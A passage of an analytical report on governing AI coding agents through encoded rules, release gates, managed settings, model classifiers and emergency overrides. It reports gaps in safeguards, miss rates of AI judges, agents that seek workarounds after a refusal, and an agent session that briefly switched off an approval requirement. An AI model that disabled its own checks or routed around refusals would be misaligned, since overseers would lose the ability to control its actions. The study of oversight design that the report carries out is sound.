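FedRAMP aims to decide within 30 days of receiving an application, but the provider must first build its checks, which may well take longer. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* lists the need for heavy involvement from providers' engineering teams as one of the lessons. The first pilot drew 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025, and FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of them during the pilot. There were few restrictions on format, and the submissions ranged from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing". None of the participants wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as SOC 2, although FedRAMP now accepts one as a starting point for Class A.

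The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, had 14 qualifying submissions at the moderate level. According to FedRAMP's recap (2026), assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. Reviews went faster when a provider stated exactly what would make a check fail, explained what each piece of evidence was for, and kept its data in a consistent format. It also helped when the assessor had reviewed the code of the checks. A company preparing for a SOC 2 audit could do all of this for its query over merged changes.

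### What official guidance asks of agents

There is still little official guidance specific to agents. NIST plans to publish *control overlays* for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes these as fully specified sets of controls, tailored from a standard baseline. One planned overlay is for single agents and another is for systems of several agents. However, the annotated outline NIST offers for download is for predictive AI.

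In the meantime, NIST's general catalog of controls applies to a change whether a person or an agent made it. CM-3 calls for each proposed change to be reviewed, approved or rejected with its security effects in mind, and for the decision to be recorded. Under AU-3, log entries should record what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. An entry that names only a developer's account doesn't meet this requirement if five agents share the account. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is the second post in a NIST blog series on agent identity and authorization.

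*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives the most direct guidance. Its ten voluntary practices are for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, protecting the monitors, retaining evidence, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work after an incident, but they do not include approval before an action.

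That document defines an incident more broadly than a company might expect. The definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise "explicit or implicit policies" the operator set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An agent that renames a database column without asking the database team could therefore cause an incident even if the norm of asking first was unwritten. But the company could hardly monitor for breaches of that norm until someone wrote it down.

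FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, similarly suggested in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping still apply to work done with agents.

### Passing the checks and being secure

A company that has to produce automated evidence may work on passing the checks instead of improving its security. Under 20x, providers largely design their own checks, so they could choose ones they expect to pass. A vendor's commentary in Federal News Network, *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026), predicts that the providers who come out ahead will have "the best evidence", not the shortest list of findings. This could encourage providers to be open about their faults,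 since a long list would matter less, but it could also encourage them to spend money on presentation.

Manual audits have the same problem, and they examine less. A company can tidy up its documents before the auditor arrives, and participants in the second pilot were glad they no longer had to rush to finish paperwork just before an audit. FedRAMP also tells assessors to inspect the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots. An assessor who does this has a fair chance of noticing a check that can't fail.

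A document that lists a provider's contact address does not show whether anyone checks the inbox. In 2025, FedRAMP tried to contact certified providers about an emergency security directive, but many messages never reached them because their inboxes and ticketing systems were poorly maintained. FedRAMP (2026) now requires providers to receive and deal with its messages, and it sends test messages to see whether they do.

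The reply is convincing about coverage, but it doesn't establish that automated evidence makes services safer. FedRAMP's figures count certifications and days, not security failures. The NIST catalog separates the strength of a protection from the confidence people can have in it. A query over every merged change can confirm that Ben approved all of Ana's changes, but it doesn't make him read them more carefully, so it adds only to the confidence.

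A cloud provider can send an agency new check results every day, but they protect the agency only if someone there reads them and acts on failures. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services.

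## Who writes the rules and who may change them

An engineer who can edit the query that lists unapproved changes can also hide an unapproved change from the auditor. How far anyone can trust a check therefore depends on who controls it, and that control consists of four roles:

| Role | For the Friday rule | Who holds it in Anthropic's guide to release gates |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the norm | Late Friday releases are too risky, except for urgent fixes | Engineering leadership, with change management and compliance |
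| Encode it | Somebody writes the ten lines of Rego | A platform engineer |
| Approve the encoding | Somebody confirms that the ten lines match the norm | Nobody named |
| Switch it off | Somebody can stop the release tool from applying the rule | The platform or IT administrator |

In Anthropic's guide, leadership lists the approvals that humans must still give once agents do the work. A platform engineer, who maintains the tools that other engineers use, turns each one into a hook. Hooks that a team may change go into the project's settings, and non-negotiable ones go into settings that an administrator controls.

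The guide doesn't assign anyone to compare the finished hook with leadership's list, so a company might not notice that the sample hook ignores who approved the ticket.

In a small company, one person may have to hold several roles, but some combinations are riskier than others. If the same person encodes and approves a rule, a misreading of the norm is likely to go uncorrected. A rule is only advice if the person or agent it restricts can switch it off, as an agent session at Bashi AI briefly did with the approval requirement.

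### What managed settings prevent

An engineer can disable a hook defined in a project's settings by adding one line to a local file. *Managed settings* let an administrator control this instead, because Claude Code doesn't let an engineer's or a project's settings override a managed value.

Anthropic's sample for a regulated company uses managed settings to keep the agent away from password files, to run its shell commands in a sandbox (a restricted environment) and to enforce the release gate. The gate's script is in a folder that only an administrator can write to. If the script were in the project folder, an engineer could edit it to allow every release, without changing the managed settings.

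The protection has several gaps:

- The settings restrict the agent more than the engineer. An engineer can type a command at a special prompt in Claude Code and run it outside the sandbox, with the same access as in any other terminal.
- An engineer's own settings can still loosen parts of the sandbox, for example by listing commands to run outside it.
- An administrator can send the settings from an online console, but engineers can get around these on devices that the company doesn't manage. Claude Code also bypasses them when it uses an outside provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Installing the settings with device-management software is more secure.
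- If a company uses both methods, Claude Code checks the console first. By default, a single policy setting there makes it ignore the installed file without a warning, apart from the settings it reads from every source.

The last gap is worrying because an administrator could switch off protections on every machine by setting one harmless option in the console, without trying to evade the rules.

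The sample also blocks nearly all hooks outside managed settings. A team would lose its own hooks, such as one that stops the agent from editing tests during a bug fix. To keep them, the team has to ask the administrator to add them to the managed settings or distribute them in an approved plugin.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

Whoever encodes a rule often ends up deciding part of the norm. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, tested this with a speed limit, which seems like an easy case.

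Four academics recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data and the speed limits along the route to 52 programmers. Each programmer wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at the US Military Academy and had two weeks to do the work. One group had to apply the letter of the law. Others also worked from a specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

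The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a later article on the same research, reports that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in that hour. The route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none.

Some of this spread probably came from the different instructions. But the programmers also had to decide questions the law had left open, such as whether five minutes above the limit is one offence or one per reading, whether a longer offence should count as more serious, and whether one mile per hour over the limit is enough for a ticket. On hills, the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to it.

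Police officers decide at the roadside how strictly to apply a speed limit, and most allow drivers an extra 5 to 10 miles per hour. Lawmakers had little reason to write that tolerance down while people did the enforcing. Engineering norms have similar gaps. If a norm bans releases after 3 p.m. on Fridays, somebody has to decide whether a release that starts at 2:58 and finishes at 3:10 breaks it, and whether an agent that tries a banned release five times has committed one violation or five.

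According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), Shay and colleagues cautioned against outsourcing these choices because seemingly minor details made a large difference. They wanted someone with actual rule-making authority to decide those details. When they asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, only one said yes, provided that she could build in an exception for herself.

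Sometimes an organization wants the code to differ from the written rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes a deliberate gap between a clear rule and how baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes enforces it. Choosing such a gap is a decision about the norm, so the person encoding the rule shouldn't make it alone.

### When an expert joins the programmer

An obvious remedy is to pair the programmer with someone who knows the norm. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with fifteen small teams. Nine had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, to turn a short passage of US bankruptcy law into a tool that tells people which debts bankruptcy won't cancel.

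The passage covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and courts assess each debt separately. Only two of the fifteen tools did so correctly, one from each type of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this didn't seem right, but still took it to be what the text meant.

The law students understood the passage better, but the code left out much of what they understood. Some gave their partners outlines or flowcharts that omitted people with more than one kind of debt. The programmers treated these documents as final, even when the law students later asked for something different. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. One programmer found an error, ran the program again with slightly different inputs and declared the bug gone, and the law student accepted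 this.

The passage also makes an exception for student loans that would cause "undue hardship", which judges decide case by case. None of the teams of computer scientists recognized the phrase as ambiguous, and most asked users whether it applied to them. All the law students recognized the ambiguity, but five of the six teams made the standard stricter so that a program could apply it. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line.

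An engineer who encodes "urgent" is similarly tempted to define it as the site being down, because a program can easily check that. This definition would exclude a broken discount code, even at a company that has always treated one as urgent.

In the one mixed team that succeeded, the partners kept checking each other's understanding. The law student asked what each program file did and eventually wrote the instructions in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The programmer asked about the court cases that the law student read aloud. One success is weak evidence for a method. Most participants were also students working for a few hours, so an experienced team would probably do better. But a platform engineer who encodes another department's policy in an afternoon is in much the same position as these programmers.

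Experts can also disagree with one another. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a study in which legally trained people encoded Australia's Copyright Act and produced different results unless they had first agreed on key terms.

Not every expert can approve an encoding. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for law, describes a test in which French lawyers read encoded US tax law. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, they could follow the gist, but many would not certify that the code matched the law exactly. The researchers think this was because the lawyers didn't know US tax law. If so, an approver needs to know the norm well and have some help with the code.

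### A central team or the team that does the work

A central platform or compliance team is the natural choice to write a rule when the people it restricts would gain from loosening it. For example, engineers who want to release at five on a Friday shouldn't be able to move the release cut-off to six. A central team can also protect people outside the project, such as the owners of a program that reads a column the project wants to rename. With central rules, auditors can examine one version of each rule instead of a different one for every team.

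The main objection to having a central team write the rules is that it often lacks the project or task details that most policies in the survey by Zheng and colleagues depended on. A central team can require tests before every commit in 200 repositories, but it must find the right test command for each one and notice when that command changes. If it gets a command wrong, engineers in that repository can't commit until the central team fixes the rule.

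The team that does the work knows its test command and what its members mean by "urgent". When a rule wrongly blocks work, the team notices the same day and can correct the rule in the same pull request as the code. But a team that writes its own rules also has a conflict of interest. An approaching deadline gives it a reason to loosen a rule just when the rule is most needed, and nobody outside the team may notice.

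One compromise is to let the team write the rule and have someone else approve it. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Security Team Review and Approve AI Agent Execution Policies?* (2026) describes this arrangement for its product NemoClaw. A developer writes a file that sets which parts of the network and file system an agent can reach, and a security engineer reviews it as a pull request. At installation, the software verifies a digest, a short fingerprint of the configuration, to help ensure that only an approved version runs. This description comes from the vendor and doesn't show that such reviews catch mistakes.

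### Rules that an agent writes

An agent working on a task has often already read the facts that a central team would have to look up, such as the test command and the user's request. This is the main argument for having the agent write rules, and the idea behind ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system.

Writing rules this way is also cheap. Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 policies from instruction files into ActPlane's rule language. All of them compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The average cost was under 3 cents, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer to do the work. But a rule that compiles can still be wrong, as ActPlane's false blocks showed.

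The main objection is that an agent able to write rules might also give itself permissions. ActPlane's answer is that an agent may add restrictions but never loosen the ones it inherited. For example:

1. Before the agent starts, the company loads a rule that blocks commits until the tests have passed.
2. The agent's task needs no new libraries, so it adds a rule that blocks the install command.
3. The agent starts a second agent to update the documentation and blocks it from running the database tool as well.
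4. The second agent inherits all three restrictions. It can add a fourth, but it can't remove any of the others.

A checker in the kernel rejects any new rule that would weaken an inherited one. If the company's rule exempts work that carries a certain label, the checker also prevents the agent from creating that label itself.

Claude Code follows the same principle in one small way. Under Anthropic's managed settings, an engineer can still start a session with an option that removes tools from the agent, but Claude Code ignores the option that pre-approves tools.

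Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee for inherited rules because the agent can't change them. The agent's own rules provide only "compliance assistance", since an agent that has misunderstood its task or is following an attacker's instructions may write a useless rule or none at all. These rules can still help an agent that intends to comply by catching its mistakes later in the session.

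ActPlane gives higher authority to any rule loaded before the agent starts, whether a person or another model wrote it. This protects the rule from tampering, whether or not it is correct. A protected rule can also be too narrow. For example, a rule that matches the `git` command misses a custom program that does the same job.

Zheng and colleagues do not let agents add rules about the order of actions during a session, leaving this to future work. Those are the rules that most often depend on what the agent has read.

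ActPlane doesn't separate all four roles either, because whoever wrote a rule can also disable it. A company that wants a different person to decide when a rule is disabled has to arrange that itself.

These three authors can work together. A central team could write the few rules whose breach would harm other people or be hard to undo, such as a ban on deleting production data. It could also require tests and let each team supply the command that runs them. The agent could then add limits for the task at hand. People would still decide the norm in each case, because an agent doesn't gain the authority to decide whether tests matter by knowing how to run them.

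### Changing a rule

A small edit can weaken a rule as much as switching it off. Suppose somebody proposes moving the Friday cut-off from 3 p.m. to 5 p.m. The team needs four safeguards:

| Safeguard | For this change |
|---|---|
| A named owner | The release manager, who answers for the norm, has to agree |
| A stated reason | The people who repair broken releases now work until 8 p.m. on Fridays |
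| Tests | The tool now allows an ordinary release at 4 p.m. and still refuses one at 5:30 p.m. |
| Review by someone other than the author | A colleague compares the new rule with the norm and the reason |

A rule's owner should be someone who can decide the norm, and that is often not the person who wrote the code. Naming a role, such as release manager, rather than a person helps the rule keep an owner when somebody leaves.

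The reason lets a later reader tell when the rule should change again. If the repair team goes back to finishing at five, the cut-off should move back too. Each ActPlane rule includes a reason, which the agent receives when the rule blocks it, so the same sentence can explain the rule to the agent and to the next engineer who edits it.

Tests let the owner approve an encoding without reading code. A release manager may not be able to check ten lines of Rego, but she can say whether the tool should allow a given release at a given time. If she decides this before she sees the rule's output, the programmer can turn her answers into tests. None of these studies tried this arrangement, but it would have given the law students in the bankruptcy experiment a clear role in testing. A test case with a person who owes both child support and a student loan would probably have exposed many of the faulty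 tools.

The tests should include actions the rule must allow as well as ones it must refuse. After ActPlane's rules failed to correct 28 violations, Zheng and colleagues showed the model what had happened and let it revise the rules once. The revised rules worked in 26 of the 28 cases. But the researchers reran only those 28, so nobody knows whether the new rules also blocked more permitted work.

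A rule's reviewer must be as independent of its author as a code reviewer is of the programmer. The review should also cover related files, including the list of duty managers and the managed settings, because editing either can change who may release on a Friday. Robohub reports that Shay and colleagues also wanted the code used for automated enforcement to be open to examination. Inside a company, this would let engineers subject to a rule point out mistakes that its author and reviewer missed.

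A team might reasonably require less review for changes that tighten a rule than for changes that loosen it, in the spirit of ActPlane. It should still run the tests on both, because a tighter rule can cause new false blocks.

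## Edge cases, exceptions and emergencies

Even when a rule has an owner, a reason and good tests, a case will eventually come up that nobody considered when writing it. For example, the Friday rule lets a duty manager declare a fix urgent, but it doesn't cover a night when the only duty manager is on a plane.

### Why nobody can list every exception

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known explanation of why rules leave some cases unclear in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule against taking vehicles into a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words *open texture*. He thought better drafting could not remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. In the park example, nobody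 has had to weigh a child's fun against the quiet of the park until a child turns up with a toy car.

The second problem is harder for an engineering team. If the team has never discussed whether a security hole that nobody has exploited yet justifies a Friday night release, it has no norm to write down, and an interviewer who asks about it will get a new decision.

A rule can also give the wrong result when it clearly applies. The legal scholar Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's example, imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose gives little reason to keep it out.

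In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer explained that every rule generalizes about what usually serves some purpose, so it will cover too much in some cases and too little in others. If a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy customers, the ban also excludes a quiet guide dog and does nothing about other nuisances. Likewise, a ban on releases after 3 p.m. on Fridays blocks a spelling correction at 4 p.m. and allows a risky release at 2:55.

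Schauer did not conclude that people should set a rule aside whenever following it fails to serve its purpose. If they did, the rule would have no effect of its own, and everyone would be back to judging each case. One reason to have rules is that an organization doesn't want everyone to make that judgement. An agent that may release whenever it concludes that a release is safe isn't bound by the Friday rule.

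### When precision pays for itself

Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), compared how much work rules and standards take. In his terms, a *rule*, such as a speed limit, is fixed before people act, whereas a *standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves much of the content to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, both for the people trying to follow them and for the judge. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

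Because agents act often, a precise rule soon saves more time than it took to write. If a rule takes eight hours to write and test, and each decision it replaces would take a person two minutes, it makes up that time after 240 decisions. Agents that make 200 requests a day reach that number on the second day.

By the same arithmetic, a long definition of "urgent" is hard to justify. If the team has four urgent late releases a year and each takes 15 minutes to judge, a definition that takes eight hours to write would need eight years to save that much time. The team would do better to write a precise rule for ordinary releases and leave the exception to somebody's judgement. Kaplow's argument also covers mistakes, so a definition could still be worth the time if people kept misjudging urgency.

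Language models can apply a vague standard in seconds, so saving people's time becomes a weaker reason for a team to write a precise rule. The model's error rate becomes a more important consideration.

### An urgent fix on a Friday night

At 9 p.m. on a Friday, the maintainers of a library used by the checkout service announce a security hole that attackers are already exploiting. An agent upgrades the library, the tests pass, and the agent asks to release the new version. The release tool blocks the request because no duty manager has declared the fix urgent, and the duty manager doesn't answer. The team could have prepared for this in five ways.

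**An exception in the rule.** The rule could allow a late release that only upgrades a library with a published critical security hole. This might work tonight, but the severity rating doesn't account for how the company uses the library. The exception would allow a risky upgrade even if the hole doesn't affect the checkout service, and the rule would still block a fix for a hole in the company's own code, because no public list includes it. The rating may also appear only after attacks have started. Adding an exception for each of these cases would leave other gaps.

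The release tool could ask someone else for approval. This doesn't help when nobody is there to answer, and Claude Code treats an unanswered question as a refusal. A list of backup approvers helps, but the person who answers may know little about the checkout service and have only the agent's summary. People also get used to agreeing. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. A backup approver might therefore look more carefully at a short plan that states the risk and how to undo the release than at a bare request to run a command.

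**A waiver.** A *waiver* is a recorded permission to depart from a rule, with an owner and an end date. It suits exceptions that the team can see coming. If the payments team has to move to a new data center on Friday evenings in June, somebody can record this:

```
{ "rule": "friday-release",
  "service": "payments",
  "owner": "release manager",
  "reason": "Data center move, evenings only",
  "until": "2026-06-30" }
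```

The release tool stops accepting the waiver after 30 June, so the team has to ask again if the move is late. But a waiver cannot help tonight, because somebody has to grant it beforehand. A standing waiver for all security fixes would be another exception in the rule, with the same gaps.

Waivers can also stay in force after the reason for them is gone. Companies rarely publish how many they grant or forget to withdraw. The closest figures are for standing permissions that individual developers give their agents. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. The share with such a rule was growing by about five percentage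 points every five weeks. These figures don't show how many of the rules are still needed. But a permission without an end date lasts until somebody remembers to remove it, so waivers should expire by default.

**An emergency override.** An *emergency override*, often called break-glass, bypasses the gate at once, and somebody reviews its use afterwards. Here it could work as follows:

1. The engineer on call runs an emergency command with the exact version and a reason.
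2. The tool releases only that version, and alerts the duty manager and the security team.
3. The permission expires after an hour, whether or not the engineer has used it.
4. On Monday, somebody else compares the release with the stated reason.

The main weakness of an emergency override is that the review comes after any harm, so overrides are better suited to a release the team can reverse than to a command that deletes data. The reviewer will also know the outcome, and may forgive a reckless release that happened to work. If the override is quicker than the normal route, people will start using it for fixes that could wait.

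The agent shouldn't be able to use the override, because it could then bypass every gate. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower override for its coding agent, Codex. After an automatic reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer receives this approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

A model could judge a vague term such as "urgent" by reading the announcement and checking whether the checkout service uses the affected part of the library. This case suits a model fairly well because most of the relevant facts are public or in the code. It would have more trouble with a broken discount code, whose urgency depends on the company. A model can also mistake a loosely worded request for permission. If a developer wrote "get the security fix out" before leaving at six, it is hard to tell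 whether that covers a release to production at nine.

For tonight's fix, it is probably best to try a backup approver before using the override, and to have a model prepare the facts for whoever answers. The team could also pre-approve a smaller step that gives them more time, such as taking the affected page offline.

### How often model judges are wrong

Claude Code's *auto mode* is the best-documented case of a model standing in for a human approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, so the prompts gave little protection. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier judges risky actions instead:

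1. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without consulting the classifier.
2. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning, and this second decision counts.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue it into approving something, and a hostile web page can't give it instructions. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made one up.

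The second decision cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

Other tests used harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent deliberately ambiguous operations tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hid harmful behaviour inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, and paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. That study ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so its figures don't describe Anthropic's own setup exactly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer in Codex.

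| Judge and test | Missed violations | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic employees' sessions | 17% of 52 dangerous actions | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands (August 2026) | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Auto mode, artificial attacks (August 2026) | 7%, down from 12% before improvements | – |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | 70.3% of the violations it judged | 31.9% of the permitted actions it judged |
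| Auto mode with another model, harm hidden in tools | 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of harmless twins |
| Codex's reviewer, OpenAI's tests | 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |

The first 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The much higher rates in the tests by Ji and colleagues and Wu and colleagues don't contradict it, because both groups chose cases that a judge would find difficult. Those rates are a better guide to edge cases than the rates from employees' sessions, which better reflect an ordinary day.

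The 70.3% figure excludes edits to project files, which the classifier never checked. Ji and colleagues found that these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. With those edits included, auto mode missed 81.0% of violations.

When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its auto mode classifier failed to block in employees' sessions, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not given it permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic now has the classifier look for an approval that names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. An approval normally covers one action. Auto mode also blocks production releases by default, so a request on Friday night to "get the security fix out"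 should not be enough to authorize one.

A developer can also state a limit, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier treats this as a reason to block the action until the developer lifts the limit. But it reads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code summarizes a long session, and one that has to last should be written as a rule.

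The classifier should be compared with the people it replaces. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and swapped the text of one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers guarding their own systems would probably do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the gap is so large that a tired person clicking through prompts is unlikely to be safer than the classifier.

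Human review makes more sense when a careful person has one important decision to make. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the Friday fix.

### Judging effects, and keeping some hard limits

A judge that reads only the command will miss some harm, as a hook does, however strict it is. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to delete old build files and rebuild the program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one workspace it removes only the old build, and in another it also removes the source code and its history.

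The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with no network connection, and records what changed. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 1.0% of their harmless counterparts. Without the record of effects, the same model let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

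Caper can't try out a production release this way, because restoring a workspace doesn't undo what customers have seen. The closest equivalent is to release to staging first and show the judge what happened there.

In practice, companies combine precise rules with a model judge, much as Kaplow's argument would suggest. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and the classifier judges the rest. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar division inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 typical actions, 9,280 stay within fixed limits on files and network access and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7.

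If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises changing the fixed limits instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. It recommends narrow permissions, such as permission to run the exact test command, because permission to run any Python command would remove most of the protection.

### When the checker itself fails

A check can also crash, time out or return an answer that the harness can't read. The team has to decide in advance whether the action goes ahead when that happens.

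Failing closed delays permitted work, and failing open lets some violations through. Suppose one release request in 500 breaks the norm, and each refusal costs $200 in delay. Failing closed is cheaper if the average violation would cost more than $100,000. A release that exposes customers' data could easily cost that much, but a misplaced folder won't. On the night of the security hole, a delay would cost far more than $200, so a gate that fails closed needs an emergency override that doesn't depend on the broken checker.

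The arithmetic leaves out an important difference in how soon people notice each failure. A gate that fails closed stops people's work, so they complain, while a gate that fails open can stay broken for months.

If a Claude Code hook crashes, is missing or takes too long, the action it was meant to check normally goes ahead, according to Anthropic's documentation. A mistyped path in the settings can therefore disable a hook, and the only sign is an error notice in the session. A hook script that ends with exit code 1, the conventional signal for failure, doesn't block the action either. To block the action, the script has to end with code 2 or return an explicit refusal. A team can reverse the default for hooks by setting `onFailure` to `block`. Claude Code has the opposite default for its auto mode classifier and refuses the action when the classifier gives no verdict.

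The hook default is reasonable for a script that tidies formatting but wrong for a release gate. The team should test the gate by breaking it on purpose before relying on it. Anthropic suggests leaving the script out and asking the agent to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should block.

### Wording a refusal

After a refusal, agents sometimes look for another route to the same result. The message that comes with the refusal should therefore make the approved route easy to find. In the tests of ActPlane, agents complied far more often when a block came with an explanation. On the Friday night, the release tool could return this:

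```
Refused to deploy checkout 7b1e0d4 to production.
After 3 p.m. on Fridays, a fix can be deployed only if a duty manager has declared it urgent.
No duty manager has declared this version urgent.
```

The next step is to page the duty manager, then the backup, and, if neither answers within 15 minutes, the engineer on call, who can decide on an emergency release.

Meanwhile you may release this version to staging.
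Do not use another tool or account to reach production.
```

The refusal message names the blocked action and the missing condition, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether retrying or changing the action would help. It also gives the agent something useful to do while it waits. The approved route has to include a step that only a person can take, so that the agent can't complete it alone.

OpenAI adds a general instruction to each refusal in Codex that the agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own use, the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. In one test by Wu and colleagues, Caper blocked a database migration because the database had shrunk and there was no backup. The agent then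 made a backup and ran only the migration script, without the extra step that had deleted three tables.

The wording also depends on who will read it. Claude Code sends the reason for a refusal to the agent and the reason for an approval request to the person at the keyboard. Anthropic therefore addresses its sample request for a staging release to a person: "Approve only if you own this release."

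The agent should get a different message when the checker itself fails than when the checker refuses an action. If the checker timed out, the agent should retry shortly or report the fault, and it has no reason to redesign its work. OpenAI reports timeouts to the agent separately from refusals and tells it that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

An agent sometimes keeps requesting an action after being refused. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. The system that Bhat and colleagues built stops after five failed corrections and returns no solution. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work. The security fix could then sit unreleased until Monday without anyone knowing, so in an emergency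 like this the release tool should page someone itself instead of relying on the agent.

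## How written norms, coded rules and practice drift apart

A refusal message about Friday releases helps an agent only while the handbook, the ten lines of Rego and the engineers' actual habits still agree. Each of these changes for its own reasons, and often different people change it. *Drift* is a growing difference between them, and it can open up in three places:

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
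| Written norm and coded rule | The release manager adds the day before a public holiday to the handbook, but nobody edits the Rego. The release tool still allows a release late on Thursday 24 December |
| Coded rule and practice | The release tool requires a duty manager to declare a late release urgent. One duty manager declares all of them urgent, so the tool no longer refuses anything |
| Written norm and practice | A line in the instruction file prescribes `print` for progress messages. The team moved to a logging library last spring, and every module now uses it |

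For norms about how to write software, the project's source code is the best record of practice.

### How careful people drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Seven people died in January 1986 after hot gas escaped past the rubber seals in a booster joint. Engineers had designed the joint on the assumption that gas would not damage these seals. When they found damage after an early flight, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and they later accepted worse damage in the same way. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. The engineers mostly followed the rules, since each step went through formal review. In 1985 NASA made the seals a formal constraint on launching, but the responsible manager waived it before six launches in a row.

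Her account predicts that a coded rule will loosen through properly approved changes. For example, somebody moves the Friday cut-off from 3 p.m. to 4, and later to 5, each time pointing out correctly that the last move caused no trouble. If the team updates the handbook each time, the handbook, the coded rule and practice still agree, so the team can find the problem only by comparing the rule with the reason for it.

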